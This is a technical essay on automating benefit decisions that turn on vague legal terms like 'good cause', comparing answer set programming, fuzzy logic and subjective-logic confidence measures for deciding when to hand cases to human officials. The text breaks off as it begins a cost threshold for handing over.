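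Evidence can then remove some of the levels. In one example, a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, and the programmer adds a denial that excludes adherence levels below 2. In another, based on a 2019 ruling, a man held a woman still by pressing her head while he took her earrings, and the team coded the adherence as level 4, meaning tight. These examples appear to conflict, because if 4 is tight, the denial removes the loosest levels and keeps the tight ones, which is the opposite of what the photograph suggests. The mistake would be easy to correct but easy to miss, because the program would still run normally and return plausible outcomes. An agency should test its readings on clear cases before relying on them.

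The system also handles conflicting rulings. Italy's highest court held in 2008 that neck pain was an illness, but a court in Bari held in 2022 that it was not. The principles that later rulings prevail and that higher courts prevail give opposite answers here, so the program reports a contradiction and does not choose between the rulings. It also marks any result that relies on rules learned from past judgments, because in Italy such judgments offer guidance but are not part of the legal code.

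Dovier and colleagues taught the system with about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. Across 30 test cases, the system took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a written explanation and 1.65 seconds to produce a graph of its reasoning. They do not report how often it reached the right verdict in cases it had not learned from, so the results show its speed but do not establish its accuracy.

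The two teams disagree about the best kind of solver. The solver behind s(LAW) starts from a question and works backwards through the relevant rules, which makes explanations short. Dovier and colleagues object that it can return an answer even when the program as a whole is contradictory and has no answer set. Their own solver considers the entire program, but Arias and colleagues argue that solvers of this kind produce unwieldy explanations. Each team also argues that the other's kind of solver scales badly, but neither paper compares the two on the same statute. For a benefit rule with a few conditions, contradictions matter more than speed, so an agency should check the whole program for consistency whichever solver it uses.

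### The every-reading test

Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can reasonably believe a conclusion that holds in all answer sets, while one that holds in only a few needs further analysis. Logicians call relying on the first kind of conclusion cautious reasoning and relying on the second brave reasoning. An automated system could therefore decide a case itself when every permitted reading gives the same result, and otherwise hand it to an official.

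Suppose the benefit agency permits three readings of "good cause". The strict reading covers only the claimant's own illness, the middle one also covers the illness of dependants, and the wide one covers anything beyond the claimant's control. In ASP, the rule might look like this:

```
1 { reading(strict); reading(middle); reading(wide) } 1.

good_cause :- own_illness.
good_cause :- dependant_ill, reading(middle).
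good_cause :- dependant_ill, reading(wide).
good_cause :- beyond_control, reading(wide).

keeps_benefit :- good_cause, income(X), X < 1000.
```

The first line selects exactly one reading, so each claimant's file produces three answer sets.

| Reason for absence | Income | Strict | Middle | Wide | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 960 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Decides |
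| Child was ill | 960 | Loses | Keeps | Keeps | Hands over |
| Train was cancelled | 960 | Loses | Loses | Keeps | Hands over |
| Forgot | 960 | Loses | Loses | Loses | Decides |
| Child was ill | 1,400 | Loses | Loses | Loses | Decides |

The readings give different results for the parent who earns 960, so an official decides. The parent who earns 1,400 loses the benefit under all three readings, so the flag on "good cause" makes no difference. The test also gives the right result for the rule about warnings, because under each reading the claimant either has good cause or doesn't, and keeps the benefit either way. Supervaluationists, one school in the philosophy of vagueness, similarly count a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise.

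Different readings of a vague term can lead to the same result for different reasons. The letter to the parent who earns 1,400 should give income as the ground for refusal and leave the question of good cause undecided. If the parent appeals and proves that the true figure was 960, the readings give different results, and an official has to decide whether there was good cause. The agency should therefore keep the flag on file even when it didn't affect the first decision.

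Each flagged term multiplies the number of combinations of readings, so four terms with three readings each give 81. A computer can easily check them all, but no official would want to read them. A useful hand-over would show only the terms whose reading changes the result.

### Who chooses the readings

The yes-or-no pair in s(LAW) does not avoid this question. "Holds" and "does not hold" cover every possibility, but the pair would split even on the claimant in intensive care, because one answer set would treat that claimant as lacking good cause. The agency can automate clear cases only if it lists readings that agree on them, and whoever writes the list decides which cases count as clear. If the list contained only the strict reading, the program would refuse the parent of the sick child without involving anyone, just as a programmer's closed list of reasons would. *Closing the Loop* (2026)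 acknowledges the general difficulty that a legal argument may have no uniquely correct translation into formal logic.

The choice of which readings to include need not be arbitrary, however. Adding a reading can turn an automatic decision into a hand-over, but never the reverse. An agency that is unsure whether a reading is tenable can therefore include it, because doing so may take up officials' time but won't cause a wrong decision that nobody notices. Conflicting rulings, like the Italian ones on neck pain, are a better source of readings than what a programmer can think up.

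The agency can also check the list against the sample cases that its officials have decided. In the earlier example, the three readings give the same answer for the claimant in intensive care, where the officials agreed, and different answers for the claimant whose child was ill, where the officials disagreed. If officials disagree about a case for which all the readings give the same answer, the list is probably missing a reading. The agency can use appeal decisions for the same kind of check.

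A harder problem is that the readings are vague too, as Hart observed of rules of interpretation. "Illness" and "beyond the claimant's control" both have borderline cases. If a neighbour had offered to look after the child, officials could disagree about whether the absence was beyond the parent's control. The agency can partly address this by leaving such a condition open as well, so that the program tries the wide reading both with and without it. This sends more cases to officials, but the doubt in those cases is real.

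The agency also should not treat the share of readings under which a parent qualifies as the probability that the parent is entitled to the benefit. The parent who earns 960 qualifies under two of the three readings, or 67%. Adding a fourth reading under which the parent qualifies would raise that share to 75% without any change in the law or the facts.

### RELAX

Some duties are hard to reduce to a few distinct readings. A rule might require claimants who cannot attend an interview to give notice "as early as possible", and each hour they wait makes it a little less true that they complied. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) presents a language for such requirements in self-adaptive systems. Engineers start with ordinary statements of what the system "SHALL" do, then decide which must always hold and which the system may satisfy less fully when conditions are bad, for example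 to divert resources to an emergency.

Engineers relax a requirement by adding an operator such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS LATE AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE or AS FEW AS POSSIBLE. AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO sets a target for a quantity or a frequency. Other operators, such as BEFORE and EVENTUALLY, have their usual precise meanings.

Whittle and colleagues also ask engineers to declare four uncertainty factors. In their main example, a smart fridge must detect AS MANY food packages AS POSSIBLE. The table's last column applies the same factors to a claimant's duty to give notice.

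| Factor | What engineers declare | Smart fridge | Notice of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENV | Relevant properties of the world | Where the food is, what it is and whether it has spoiled | When the claimant could first have called |
| MON | What the system can observe | Radio tags, cameras and weight sensors | Times of calls and messages, and the claimant's account |
| REL | How observations reveal those properties | Tags identify food and cameras locate it | The account suggests when the child fell ill |
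| DEP | Effects on other requirements | Incomplete data make the diet plan less reliable | Late notice makes it harder to reuse the appointment |

An agency's software can record exactly when a message arrived (MON), but not when the claimant could first have sent one (ENV). Declaring both makes it clear that the system needs the claimant's account as well as a time stamp.

The operators get their meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a membership function assigns each value a degree from 0 to 1. For the fuzzy number "roughly 2", the value 2 has degree 1, and anything below 1.5 or above 2.5 has degree 0. The degree changes steadily in between, so 1.75 has degree 0.5. For AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, the degree is 1 when there is no delay and falls as the delay grows.

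Suppose the agency decides that the degree should fall in a straight line and reach 0 after 48 hours. For a delay of t hours, up to 48, the degree is

m(t) = 1 − t/48.

Notice after 12 hours scores 1 − 12/48 = 0.75, and notice after 36 hours scores 0.25.

In the most common form of fuzzy logic, the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees. If an official rates a sick child as good cause to degree 0.7, the notice has degree 0.75 and the income condition is fully met, the whole rule holds to degree 0.7. If the claimant earns 1,400, the income condition has degree 0 and so does the whole rule. Taking the minimum therefore handles an irrelevant flag correctly, as the every-reading test does. Fuzzy logic does worse on the rule about warnings. "Or" takes the larger degree and "not" subtracts the degree from 1, so a claimant who keeps the benefit whether or not the sick child is good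 cause would keep it only to degree 0.7, the larger of 0.7 and 0.3.

*RELAX* leaves the treatment of "and" to the fuzzy logic it builds on, and other designs do not use the minimum. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026), which shares an author with *RELAX*, scores goals such as parking a robot "as soon as possible" and adds the subgoals' scores, with weights that developers can adjust. Adding lets a strong score make up for a weak one, which helps in training a robot but is wrong for a statute. A claimant who fully met two conditions and failed the third would average 0.67, although the law requires all three.

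The evidence for RELAX is thin. Its main case study used a smart home description that a German research institute had written independently, but Whittle and colleagues chose which requirements the home could relax, a decision they say belongs to the people the system serves. They report in *RELAX* that although other researchers had tried the language, no industrial partner had applied it independently. They also had not built tools to detect conflicting requirements. The study shows that engineers can write such requirements, but it does not show that the resulting degrees match anyone's judgement of how well a system performs.

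### Who draws the curve

Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, objects that RELAX lets designers make a decision that isn't theirs to make. They could interpret "as soon as possible" as two minutes, twenty minutes or four hours, when the people who asked for the system might accept only one of these. He also argues that a requirement is useful only if someone can tell when the system has violated it. In RELAX, the curve for AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE approaches 0 but never reaches it, so no delay ever counts as a violation. A curve that reaches 0 at 48 hours fixes this, but it doesn't settle whether a degree of 0.6 or 0.3 is good enough, which Chopra also objects to.

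He proposes replacing vague requirements with measurable ones. In an example close to the agency's work, "users should not have to wait unduly long" for a licence becomes a limit of five days. In another, a duty to handle requests fairly becomes a rule of first come, first served. This is reasonable when the person who set the requirement also chooses the replacement. An agency usually lacks that authority over a statute, and a measurable substitute can lose the point of the original. For example, first come, first served is fair in most queues but not in an emergency ward.

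A graded rule still draws a sharp line if the decision is yes or no. Suppose notice counts as early enough when it scores at least 0.5. On the 48-hour curve, this is a deadline of 24 hours. A claimant who calls after 23 hours succeeds and one who calls after 25 hours fails, just as if the deadline were written into the law, except that it is now hidden in two technical settings. With the same pass mark, a curve that fell slowly at first and steeply later would give a later deadline.

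Learning from experience also leaves open who has authority over the curve. In *Modeling Uncertainty and Evolving Self-Adaptive Software*, Yang, Jin and Li (2017) have stakeholders and analysts set the fuzzy properties, then let the software adjust the curves while it runs. They tested this on a mobile application that sends users information about nearby shops and found that users' preferences often didn't fit the designers' initial knowledge. Users' preferences are the right standard for an app, as they are for the smart home that learns what "warm" means, but in a benefit system the same method could gradually change what the law requires.

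Degrees are more useful where the outcome can also vary by degree. A law might reduce a payment in proportion to how late the notice was, or an agency might use the score to decide which late notices to examine first. The model in *Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-Driven Adaptation* (Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2010) includes both crisp goals, which are either satisfied or not, and fuzzy goals, which can be satisfied to a degree. The income limit would be a crisp goal, and prompt notice would be a fuzzy one.

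### Why a degree of truth is not a chance of being right

A score of 0.75 for notice after 12 hours is the degree to which the notice was early enough, not the probability that it was. The agency knows the exact delay, so it has nothing more to learn about it. Whittle and colleagues chose fuzzy logic over probability for this reason, but they once confuse the two, as Esfahani and Malek did, when they write that values near 2 are "roughly 2" with differing degrees of confidence.

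*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering of Adaptive Systems* (2011) cites a requirement that 95% of ambulances arrive within 14 minutes. Anyone with the records can count how many ambulances arrived in time, but counting how many 12-hour notices were early enough requires first deciding what "early enough" means.

The same number can also describe different situations. Suppose the agency's log is damaged, and the claimant is equally likely to have called after 6 hours or after 18. The two possible degrees are 0.875 and 0.625, which average 0.75. The agency could resolve this doubt with a telephone record, but no record would help when the delay is known to be 12 hours, which also gives 0.75.

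Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. If two conditions have degrees of truth of 0.75 and 0.7, taking the minimum gives 0.7 for both together. If these were independent probabilities, multiplying them would give 0.525. So an agency that automated every decision with a degree of truth above 0.9 could not claim that fewer than one in ten would be wrong. To make a claim about errors, it would need a degree of confidence that it had checked against past results.

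### Several readings of a graded term

An agency could combine the two techniques. Ordinary fuzzy logic is poorly suited to rules with exceptions, so a line of research that includes *Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025) adds degrees of truth to answer set programming. In such a system, each curve for "as early as possible" could serve as a separate reading of the phrase.

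Suppose the agency permits curves that reach 0 after 24, 48 and 72 hours, and the pass mark is 0.5. Notice after 6 hours passes on all three curves, and notice after 40 hours fails on all three, so the system can settle the point in both cases. Notice after 20 hours scores 0.17, 0.58 and 0.72, so it fails on one curve and passes on two, and an official decides whether it was early enough. No single curve now determines the outcome, which answers part of Chopra's objection. But the agency would get the same results from three plain deadlines of 12, 24 and 36 hours, which officials and claimants would find much easier to understand and challenge. For a yes-or-no decision, the curves add nothing to the readings. They are worth the complexity only when the degree itself affects the outcome, as with a payment that shrinks with each hour of delay.

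## Attaching a degree of confidence to the output

Running a rule under several readings of "good cause" identifies the cases whose result depends on that term. An official who receives such a case also needs to know how well the file supports each answer and whether a phone call might settle it. To carry that information from the flagged term to the result, the program has to compute with more values than true and false.

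### A Boolean with a probability

The simplest way to attach confidence to an output is to add a single number. *Incorporating Measurement Uncertainty into OCL/UML Primitive Datatypes* (Bertoa, Burgueño and colleagues, 2019) extends two standard languages for describing software so that values include their uncertainty. A measured quantity becomes a pair such as 960 ± 24, and a true-or-false value becomes a UBoolean, which pairs the truth value with the probability that it is correct.

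Suppose the benefit agency knows from past checks that the errors in recorded incomes have a standard deviation of 24. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a recorded income of 960 gives a probability of about 0.95 that the true income is under 1,000. The comparison then returns (true, 0.95), and the program passes the probability to the next step. To combine two independent conditions with "and", the program multiplies their probabilities.

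One number is enough for the income, because the agency has records of past errors, but not for "good cause". Suppose two claimants' reasons both receive a probability of 0.5. Officials have decided 1,000 cases very like the first claimant's and accepted half of them. The second claimant's note is illegible, so nobody knows why the claimant missed the interview. A phone call would probably settle the second case and would hardly affect the first, but the probabilities don't show this difference. Burgueño, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dealing with belief uncertainty in domain models* that 0.5 is already quite informative, since it means that a statement and its opposite are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing has no grounds for that claim.

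### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, devised by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, separates ignorance from an even chance. It describes a person's view of a statement with four numbers, (b, d, u, a), together called an opinion:

- b, the belief, is the support for the statement being true.
- d, the disbelief, is the support for its being false.
- u, the uncertainty, is the share committed to neither.
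- a, the base rate, is the probability that the statement would have without any evidence about this case.

The first three always add up to 1. To turn an opinion into a single probability, subjective logic divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

P = b + a × u.

P is the projected probability. With a base rate of 0.5, the illegible note gives the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5), and the 1,000 evenly split cases give roughly (0.499, 0.499, 0.002, 0.5). Both have a projected probability of 0.5, but they differ in the third number, the uncertainty. Uncertainty here measures only how little evidence there is, not how close the evidence is to an even split.

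The numbers for the 1,000 cases come from a formula that Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, gives for turning counts into opinions. If r observations favour a statement and s count against it, then

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

His example is an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. After seven red draws and one black, the opinion that the next ball will be red is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5), so P is 0.8. Each opinion with some uncertainty also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the probability is. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates.

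Burgueño and colleagues store opinions in a data type called SBoolean, which can also hold ordinary probabilities because a UBoolean with the value true and confidence c becomes the opinion (c, 1 − c, 0, c).

### Carrying confidence through the rule

Suppose an official reads the thin file on the sick child and gives "good cause" the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5). The projected probability is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The income condition has a known error rate, so its UBoolean converts to (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0.95).

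The claimant keeps the benefit only if both conditions hold. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) sets out the rule for "and", which assumes that the opinions X and Y are independent:

- b = bX·bY + [(1 − aX)·aY·bX·uY + aX·(1 − aY)·uX·bY] / (1 − aX·aY)
- d = dX + dY − dX·dY
- u = uX·uY + [(1 − aY)·bX·uY + (1 − aX)·uX·bY] / (1 − aX·aY)
- a = aX·aY

The income opinion has no uncertainty, so every term that contains uY disappears:

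- b = 0.6 × 0.95 + (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.95)/0.525 ≈ 0.584
- d = 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145
- u = (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.95)/0.525 ≈ 0.271
- a = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

The result is about (0.584, 0.145, 0.271, 0.475). Its projected probability is 0.7125, which is also what multiplying 0.75 by 0.95 gives.

A program that reported only 0.71 would not show an official whether further enquiries could change the result. Another claimant, whose good cause has the opinion (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), would also get 0.71, but with no uncertainty, so further enquiries would be pointless. For the parent of the sick child, enquiries that resolved all the uncertainty about good cause in the parent's favour would raise the probability to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and enquiries that resolved it all the other way would lower it to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

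The single number also doesn't show that about 0.13 of the 0.71 comes from an assumed base rate rather than the file. If officials normally accept only 20% of such reasons, the base rate for good cause should be 0.2, and the final probability drops to 0.63. The program should therefore report the whole opinion and the opinions that went into it, so that the official can see that all the uncertainty comes from "good cause".

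The split between belief and uncertainty is less exact than the projected probability. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (Zennaro, Ivanovska and Jøsang, 2018) explains that the rules of subjective logic are fast approximations to operations on probability distributions, without formal limits on the error. It proposes measuring the error by simulation, drawing many random values from the original distributions and combining them directly.

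The benefit case is simple enough to check by hand. The true standard deviation of the combined probability is 0.149, and the opinion above implies 0.156, which is close. If a programmer had left the base rate for income at the usual default of 0.5, the reported uncertainty would fall from 0.27 to 0.19 and the implied standard deviation to 0.133, although the evidence is the same. The final probability would still be 0.7125, because the base rate has no effect on the projected probability of an opinion without uncertainty. An agency that acts on the uncertainty figure needs to set its base rates in advance and ignore small differences in that figure.

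### Combining the opinions of several officials

Subjective logic has several operators for merging different people's opinions about the same statement, a process called fusion. The right operator depends on where the opinions came from.

Burgueño and colleagues compare the operators using a smart home whose three occupants, Ada, Bob and Cam, trust the temperature and humidity sensors to different degrees. Their opinions on whether the air conditioning should be on have projected probabilities of 0.265, 0.485 and 0.571. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying each operator to these opinions.

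| Operator | When it fits | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief constraint | People have made up their minds and will not compromise | 0.010 | 0.309 |
| Consensus and compromise | People share the same evidence and accept a vague result where they conflict | 0.017 | 0.503 |
| Aleatory cumulative | Each person has independent evidence about a random process, such as a coin | 0.040 | 0.493 |
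| Epistemic cumulative | Each person has independent evidence about a fact, such as who was at a crime scene | 0.852 | 0.493 |
| Averaging | People share the same evidence, and every opinion counts, even an uninformed one | 0.111 | 0.499 |
| Weighted | People share the same evidence, and more certain opinions count for more | 0.093 | 0.507 |

With a threshold of 0.5, two of the six fusion operators (weighted fusion, and consensus and compromise) turn the air conditioning on, and the other four leave it off. Burgueño and colleagues argue that only those two suit the situation. Their reasons are sensible, but the result is odd because two of the three occupants were below 0.5. Cam's opinion decides the result because it carries the most weight. The paper describes Cam as unsure about both sensors, but Cam's belief and disbelief are both high and nearly equal, which leaves an uncertainty of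 only 0.051. Subjective logic treats this as a well-informed opinion.

The uncertainty column varies even more, from 0.010 to 0.852 for the same three opinions, depending on the operator. The consensus and compromise operator is meant to turn conflict into uncertainty, but its result here is less uncertain than any of the occupants' opinions. A fused uncertainty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which operator produced it.

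Officials who assess the same file share their evidence, so the cumulative operators are wrong for combining their opinions. If two officials both hold the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5), averaging leaves it unchanged. Aleatory cumulative fusion would treat the file as two separate bodies of evidence and cut the uncertainty to 0.18. With ten such officials, the uncertainty would fall to 0.04, although nobody had learned anything new about the child. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) recommends averaging for observers who, like these officials, have assessed the same evidence and may have interpreted it differently. Cumulative fusion would suit a question of fact with separate witnesses, such as a doctor and a neighbour who each reported whether the child was ill.

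One overconfident official can also override everyone else. An opinion with zero uncertainty stands for an infinite amount of evidence. When one is present, cumulative and averaging fusion discard all opinions based on finite evidence, as van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018) explain in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*. If nine officials lean against a claimant and a tenth enters (1, 0, 0, 0.5), the fused opinion is complete belief. They also corrected earlier formulas that divided by zero in some cases where opinions with and without uncertainty were combined. The simplest safeguard is to stop officials from entering zero uncertainty for a vague term.

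Even with a suitable fusion operator, ten officials who all lean mildly towards the claimant can produce a fused opinion similar to that of ten who are sharply divided. The agency should therefore keep the separate opinions with the fused one, so that any disagreement remains visible.

### Six applications and a study with 14 participants

Burgueño and colleagues built a plug-in for a commercial modelling tool and tried the method on six applications: the smart home, historical place names in North Africa, automatically generated software tests, reviews of a video game, weather forecasts for planning outdoor activities, and hotel recommendations for a group of friends.

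The history example comes closest to the agency's problem. Three fictional researchers want to announce that a ruler named Hammad belonged to the Banu Hammad dynasty. The claim is true only if the ruler existed, the dynasty existed, and he belonged to it. The program combines each researcher's opinions on these three points with "and", then fuses the results by averaging. The outcome is (0.26, 0.37, 0.37, 0.05), with a projected probability of 0.28, and the researchers decide to study the sources further before telling the press. The uncertainty is useful here because it indicates that more research might change the answer.

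The video game example shows how much the result depends on the person who assigns the numbers. Burgueño and colleagues took four reviews that discuss whether the publisher's stated minimum processor is adequate, and translated each into an opinion. They counted every vote for a review as another person with the same opinion, which gave 199 opinions. Of these, 132 leaned against the publisher's claim, but 114 of those came from a review based on hearsay, which had an uncertainty of 0.67. Weighted fusion gave (0.587, 0.314, 0.099, 0.5), or a probability of 0.64 that the claim is true. The paper describes the fused uncertainty of 0.099 as almost 1%, but it is almost 10%. A more basic weakness is that a reader who marks a review as helpful doesn't necessarily agree with it.

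Seventeen people qualified for the user study. Three took part in a pilot, whose results the researchers discarded, and 14 in the main study in Málaga and Barcelona in November 2021. Most had a university degree and knew software modelling well, but they rated their knowledge of uncertainty at a median of 2 out of 5. In a three-hour session, they learned the notation, added their own opinions to a small model about the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and then worked in groups to agree on an element of another model. They did the group task first without fusion operators and then with them.

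All the groups reached agreement even without the operators. Some voted, one participant let the others decide, and one group came up with its own fusion method, averaging the numbers. Participants found the task easier with the operators but had trouble choosing one. They rated the notation at a median of 4 out of 5 for both ease of use and expressiveness. One participant objected that a decision is wiser when people debate it aloud and weigh it themselves.

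The study shows that people with this background can learn the method in an afternoon, but not that the method leads to better decisions, because the researchers did not compare the groups' conclusions with a correct answer. Every group also used the operators second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Officials and claimants, who rarely know any software modelling, might find the notation much harder.

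### Updating confidence while a system runs

An agency may also want to track its confidence in the program as a whole. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) does this for a driver-assistance system that has to recognise road works. A safety argument uses evidence to support claims, which in turn support the conclusion that a system is safe. One claim in the paper's example is that a component detects traffic cones reliably. In tests before use, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the opinion (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). The researchers then add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

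While the system runs, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame fails if the component misses at least half of the cones within range. Ten good frames give an opinion of about (0.83, 0, 0.17), and eight good frames with two failures give (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). The method updates the original claim in two steps:

1. Cumulative fusion adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces the uncertainty.
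2. If any frames failed, a second operator moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of failure.

With ordinary counting, two bad frames would hardly lower confidence after thousands of successes. The second step makes confidence drop at once and recover slowly, which Herd and Heinemann consider appropriate for a safety warning. In their simulations, confidence fell when the component missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then slowly recovered. In a short night-time scene, some uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence.

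This cautious method counts each failure twice, once in the fusion and again in the penalty, so the resulting belief no longer estimates how often the component is right. The belief works as a warning, but an agency that adopted the method should not present the number to claimants or courts as an accuracy rate.

The benefit agency could monitor decisions in batches of ten, but it would struggle to identify the failures. In the simulator, the position of every cone is known, whereas the agency may learn of a mistake only months later, when a tribunal overturns a decision. Claimants who won by mistake won't appeal, nor will many who lost by mistake. The method also assumes that the batches are independent, an assumption Herd and Heinemann hope to relax. If the program relied on a superseded ruling about sick children, for example, the same error would recur across batches.

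### Where the input numbers come from

The calculations are only as reliable as the opinions that go into them. Counting past cases is less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide which cases are similar enough to count, and for a vague term that is much the same judgement as deciding the case. The opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) could not have come from counting, since by Jøsang's formula it corresponds to four cases in favour and two-thirds of a case against. An official would have had to choose these numbers by feel, and few people can explain why they chose an uncertainty of 0.3 rather than 0.2.

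In *Uncertainty-aware consistency checking in industrial settings*, Jongeling and Vallecillo let engineers mark part of a design with one of four degrees of doubt. The software translates that choice into a number, so engineers don't have to supply one.

| Engineer's mark | Opinion | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very certain | (1, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1 |
| Somewhat uncertain | (0.95, 0.025, 0.025, 0.5) | 0.96 |
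| Uncertain | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.85 |
| Very uncertain | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.63 |

This is much easier to use, but the translation from marks to probabilities is a convention. An official who marked good cause as "very uncertain" might be surprised to learn that the program recorded a 63% chance in the claimant's favour. Jongeling and Vallecillo use the marks to rank mismatches between design documents at two companies, where the order matters more than the exact values, and they let users change the translation. A benefit agency that wanted to use the values as probabilities would first have to find out how often officials accept the cases they give each mark.

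Effort is another obstacle. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, report that few practitioners use numerical confidence methods for safety arguments. They cite a study in which the main concerns were the extra effort and the lack of guidance on producing and interpreting the numbers.

### Dependent inputs and compounding errors

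The rule for "and" assumes that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several measurements use the same data set. In the benefit case, the claimant's own statement may be the only evidence for both the child's illness and the absence of casual earnings. If the claimant is unreliable, both conditions are in doubt.

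Multiplying probabilities as if the conditions were independent can cause a small or large error, depending on the numbers. Two conditions with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95 hold together with a probability between 0.70 and 0.75, however they are related, so the product, 0.7125, can't be far wrong. But for three conditions with a probability of 0.75 each, the product is 0.42, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A program can report this range when it has no information about how the conditions are related.

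The most extreme dependence is between a statement and its opposite. Under the earlier rule about warnings, claimants keep the benefit with or without good cause. A program that treated "has good cause" and "lacks good cause" as independent, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, would calculate a 0.81 chance that the claimant keeps the benefit, when the correct probability is 1. The agency should therefore run the every-reading test first and calculate confidence only for results that depend on the flagged term.

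Uncertainty also grows along a chain of reasoning. In one example from Herd and colleagues, the evidence is certain, but each step towards the conclusion has the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05). After three steps, belief in the conclusion falls to 0.86 and uncertainty rises to 0.14. A benefit decision has similar steps, from a note in the file to the child's illness, and from the illness to good cause. A program that attaches a degree of confidence to the note but treats the later steps as certain will report too much confidence.

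Two errors can also combine to cause a wrong result that neither would cause alone. *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Cámara, Troya and colleagues, describes a news website that adds servers when its response time exceeds a limit. A small measurement error doesn't push the response time over the limit, and neither does rounding the true value. But rounding the mismeasured value does, so the website adds servers it doesn't need, at extra cost.

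The same could happen to a claimant. Suppose the true income is 940, the payroll data overstate it by 15, and the program rounds to the nearest 100. Without rounding, 955 is under the limit of 1,000. Without the payroll error, 940 rounds to 900, which is also under the limit. With both, 955 rounds to 1,000 and the claimant loses the benefit. Cámara and colleagues suggest multiplying the confidence of the comparison by that of the rounding. But someone who tested each step separately would find both harmless and give each full confidence, so the product would also be full confidence. A safer check is to run the whole calculation many times with realistic errors and count how often the result changes.

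### Checking calibration without an agreed answer

Confidence is well calibrated if about 75% of the statements that receive a probability of 0.75 turn out to be true. The agency can check this for income by asking a sample of claimants for payslips. It has no comparable check for "good cause". Jongeling and Vallecillo had a similar difficulty when two design documents conflicted, because no authoritative source showed which was right. They left each conflict to the engineers.

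The agency can avoid the problem by changing the statement to "A trained official who reads this file will find good cause", which it can check against what officials decide. It could assign each of 200 cases that the program scored at about 0.75 to a randomly chosen official who has not seen the score. If the program is well calibrated, the officials should find good cause in about 150 cases, give or take 12 by chance. If they find it in only 110, the program is overconfident.

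This test measures only agreement with officials, so the agency should have tribunal members or independent advisers decide some of the cases too. A program can also be well calibrated without distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. If officials accept 75% of all reasons, a program that gives every case 0.75 will pass the test. The agency should therefore also check that officials accept reasons far more often in high-scoring cases than in low-scoring ones.

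The uncertainty figure needs a separate test from counting acceptances, because opinions with the same projected probability predict the same share of acceptances whatever their uncertainty. The agency could gather more facts in a sample of cases and have officials assess them again. If the figure is informative, opinions that started with high uncertainty should change more, on average, than those that started with low uncertainty.

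### Belief where there is no fact to find

A post on the website Modeling Languages applies degrees of belief to a vague term. In its example, a hotel's software classes a room as hot when the temperature is above 25 degrees. Mary gives this rule a credibility of 0.99. Bob, who comes from the south and often feels comfortable when the software classes the room as hot, gives it 0.5. They draw the line for "hot" in different places. Bob can already read the thermometer and knows how he feels, so further measurement would not bring him closer to Mary.

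"Good cause" raises the same problem. Suppose officials know everything about the child's fever and the neighbour's offer to help, and the case is still borderline. The opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) would represent it as a fair coin toss, with a result to wait for. The opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5) would represent it as a case with no evidence, wrongly implying that more evidence could help. If Hart is right that deciding such a case is in effect a choice, there is no hidden answer for either opinion to describe. A degree of truth would avoid this difficulty, but it would again leave open who draws the curve.

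Belief remains a suitable measure for facts, such as whether the child was really ill. It also remains suitable for how an official or a tribunal would probably decide, which the calibration test measures. A prediction that 75% of officials would accept a claimant's reason can help the agency plan its work, but it can't replace the decision, because the claimant is entitled to have someone consider whether the reason was good.

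The program can separate the two kinds of doubt by calculating confidence in the facts under each permitted reading. Suppose the evidence that the child was ill gives the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.5), or a probability of 0.9, and the income condition has a probability of 0.95 as before.

| Reading of "good cause" | Does a child's illness count? | Probability that the claimant qualifies |
|---|---|---|
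| Strict | No | 0 |
| Middle | Yes | 0.86 |
| Wide | Yes | 0.86 |

This is more useful to an official than a single figure of 0.71. A doctor's note could raise the 0.86, but no document can settle which row applies, so the official has to decide.

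## When confidence is too low: the rule for handing over

The benefit program calculates a 0.7125 probability that the parent of the sick child keeps the benefit. Whether the program should act on that figure depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much better an official would do.

### The cost threshold

Four quantities determine which option has the lower expected cost:

- p is the probability that the automated result is right.
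- L is the loss from a wrong decision.
- h is the cost of having an official review the case.
- e is the share of such cases that the official gets wrong.

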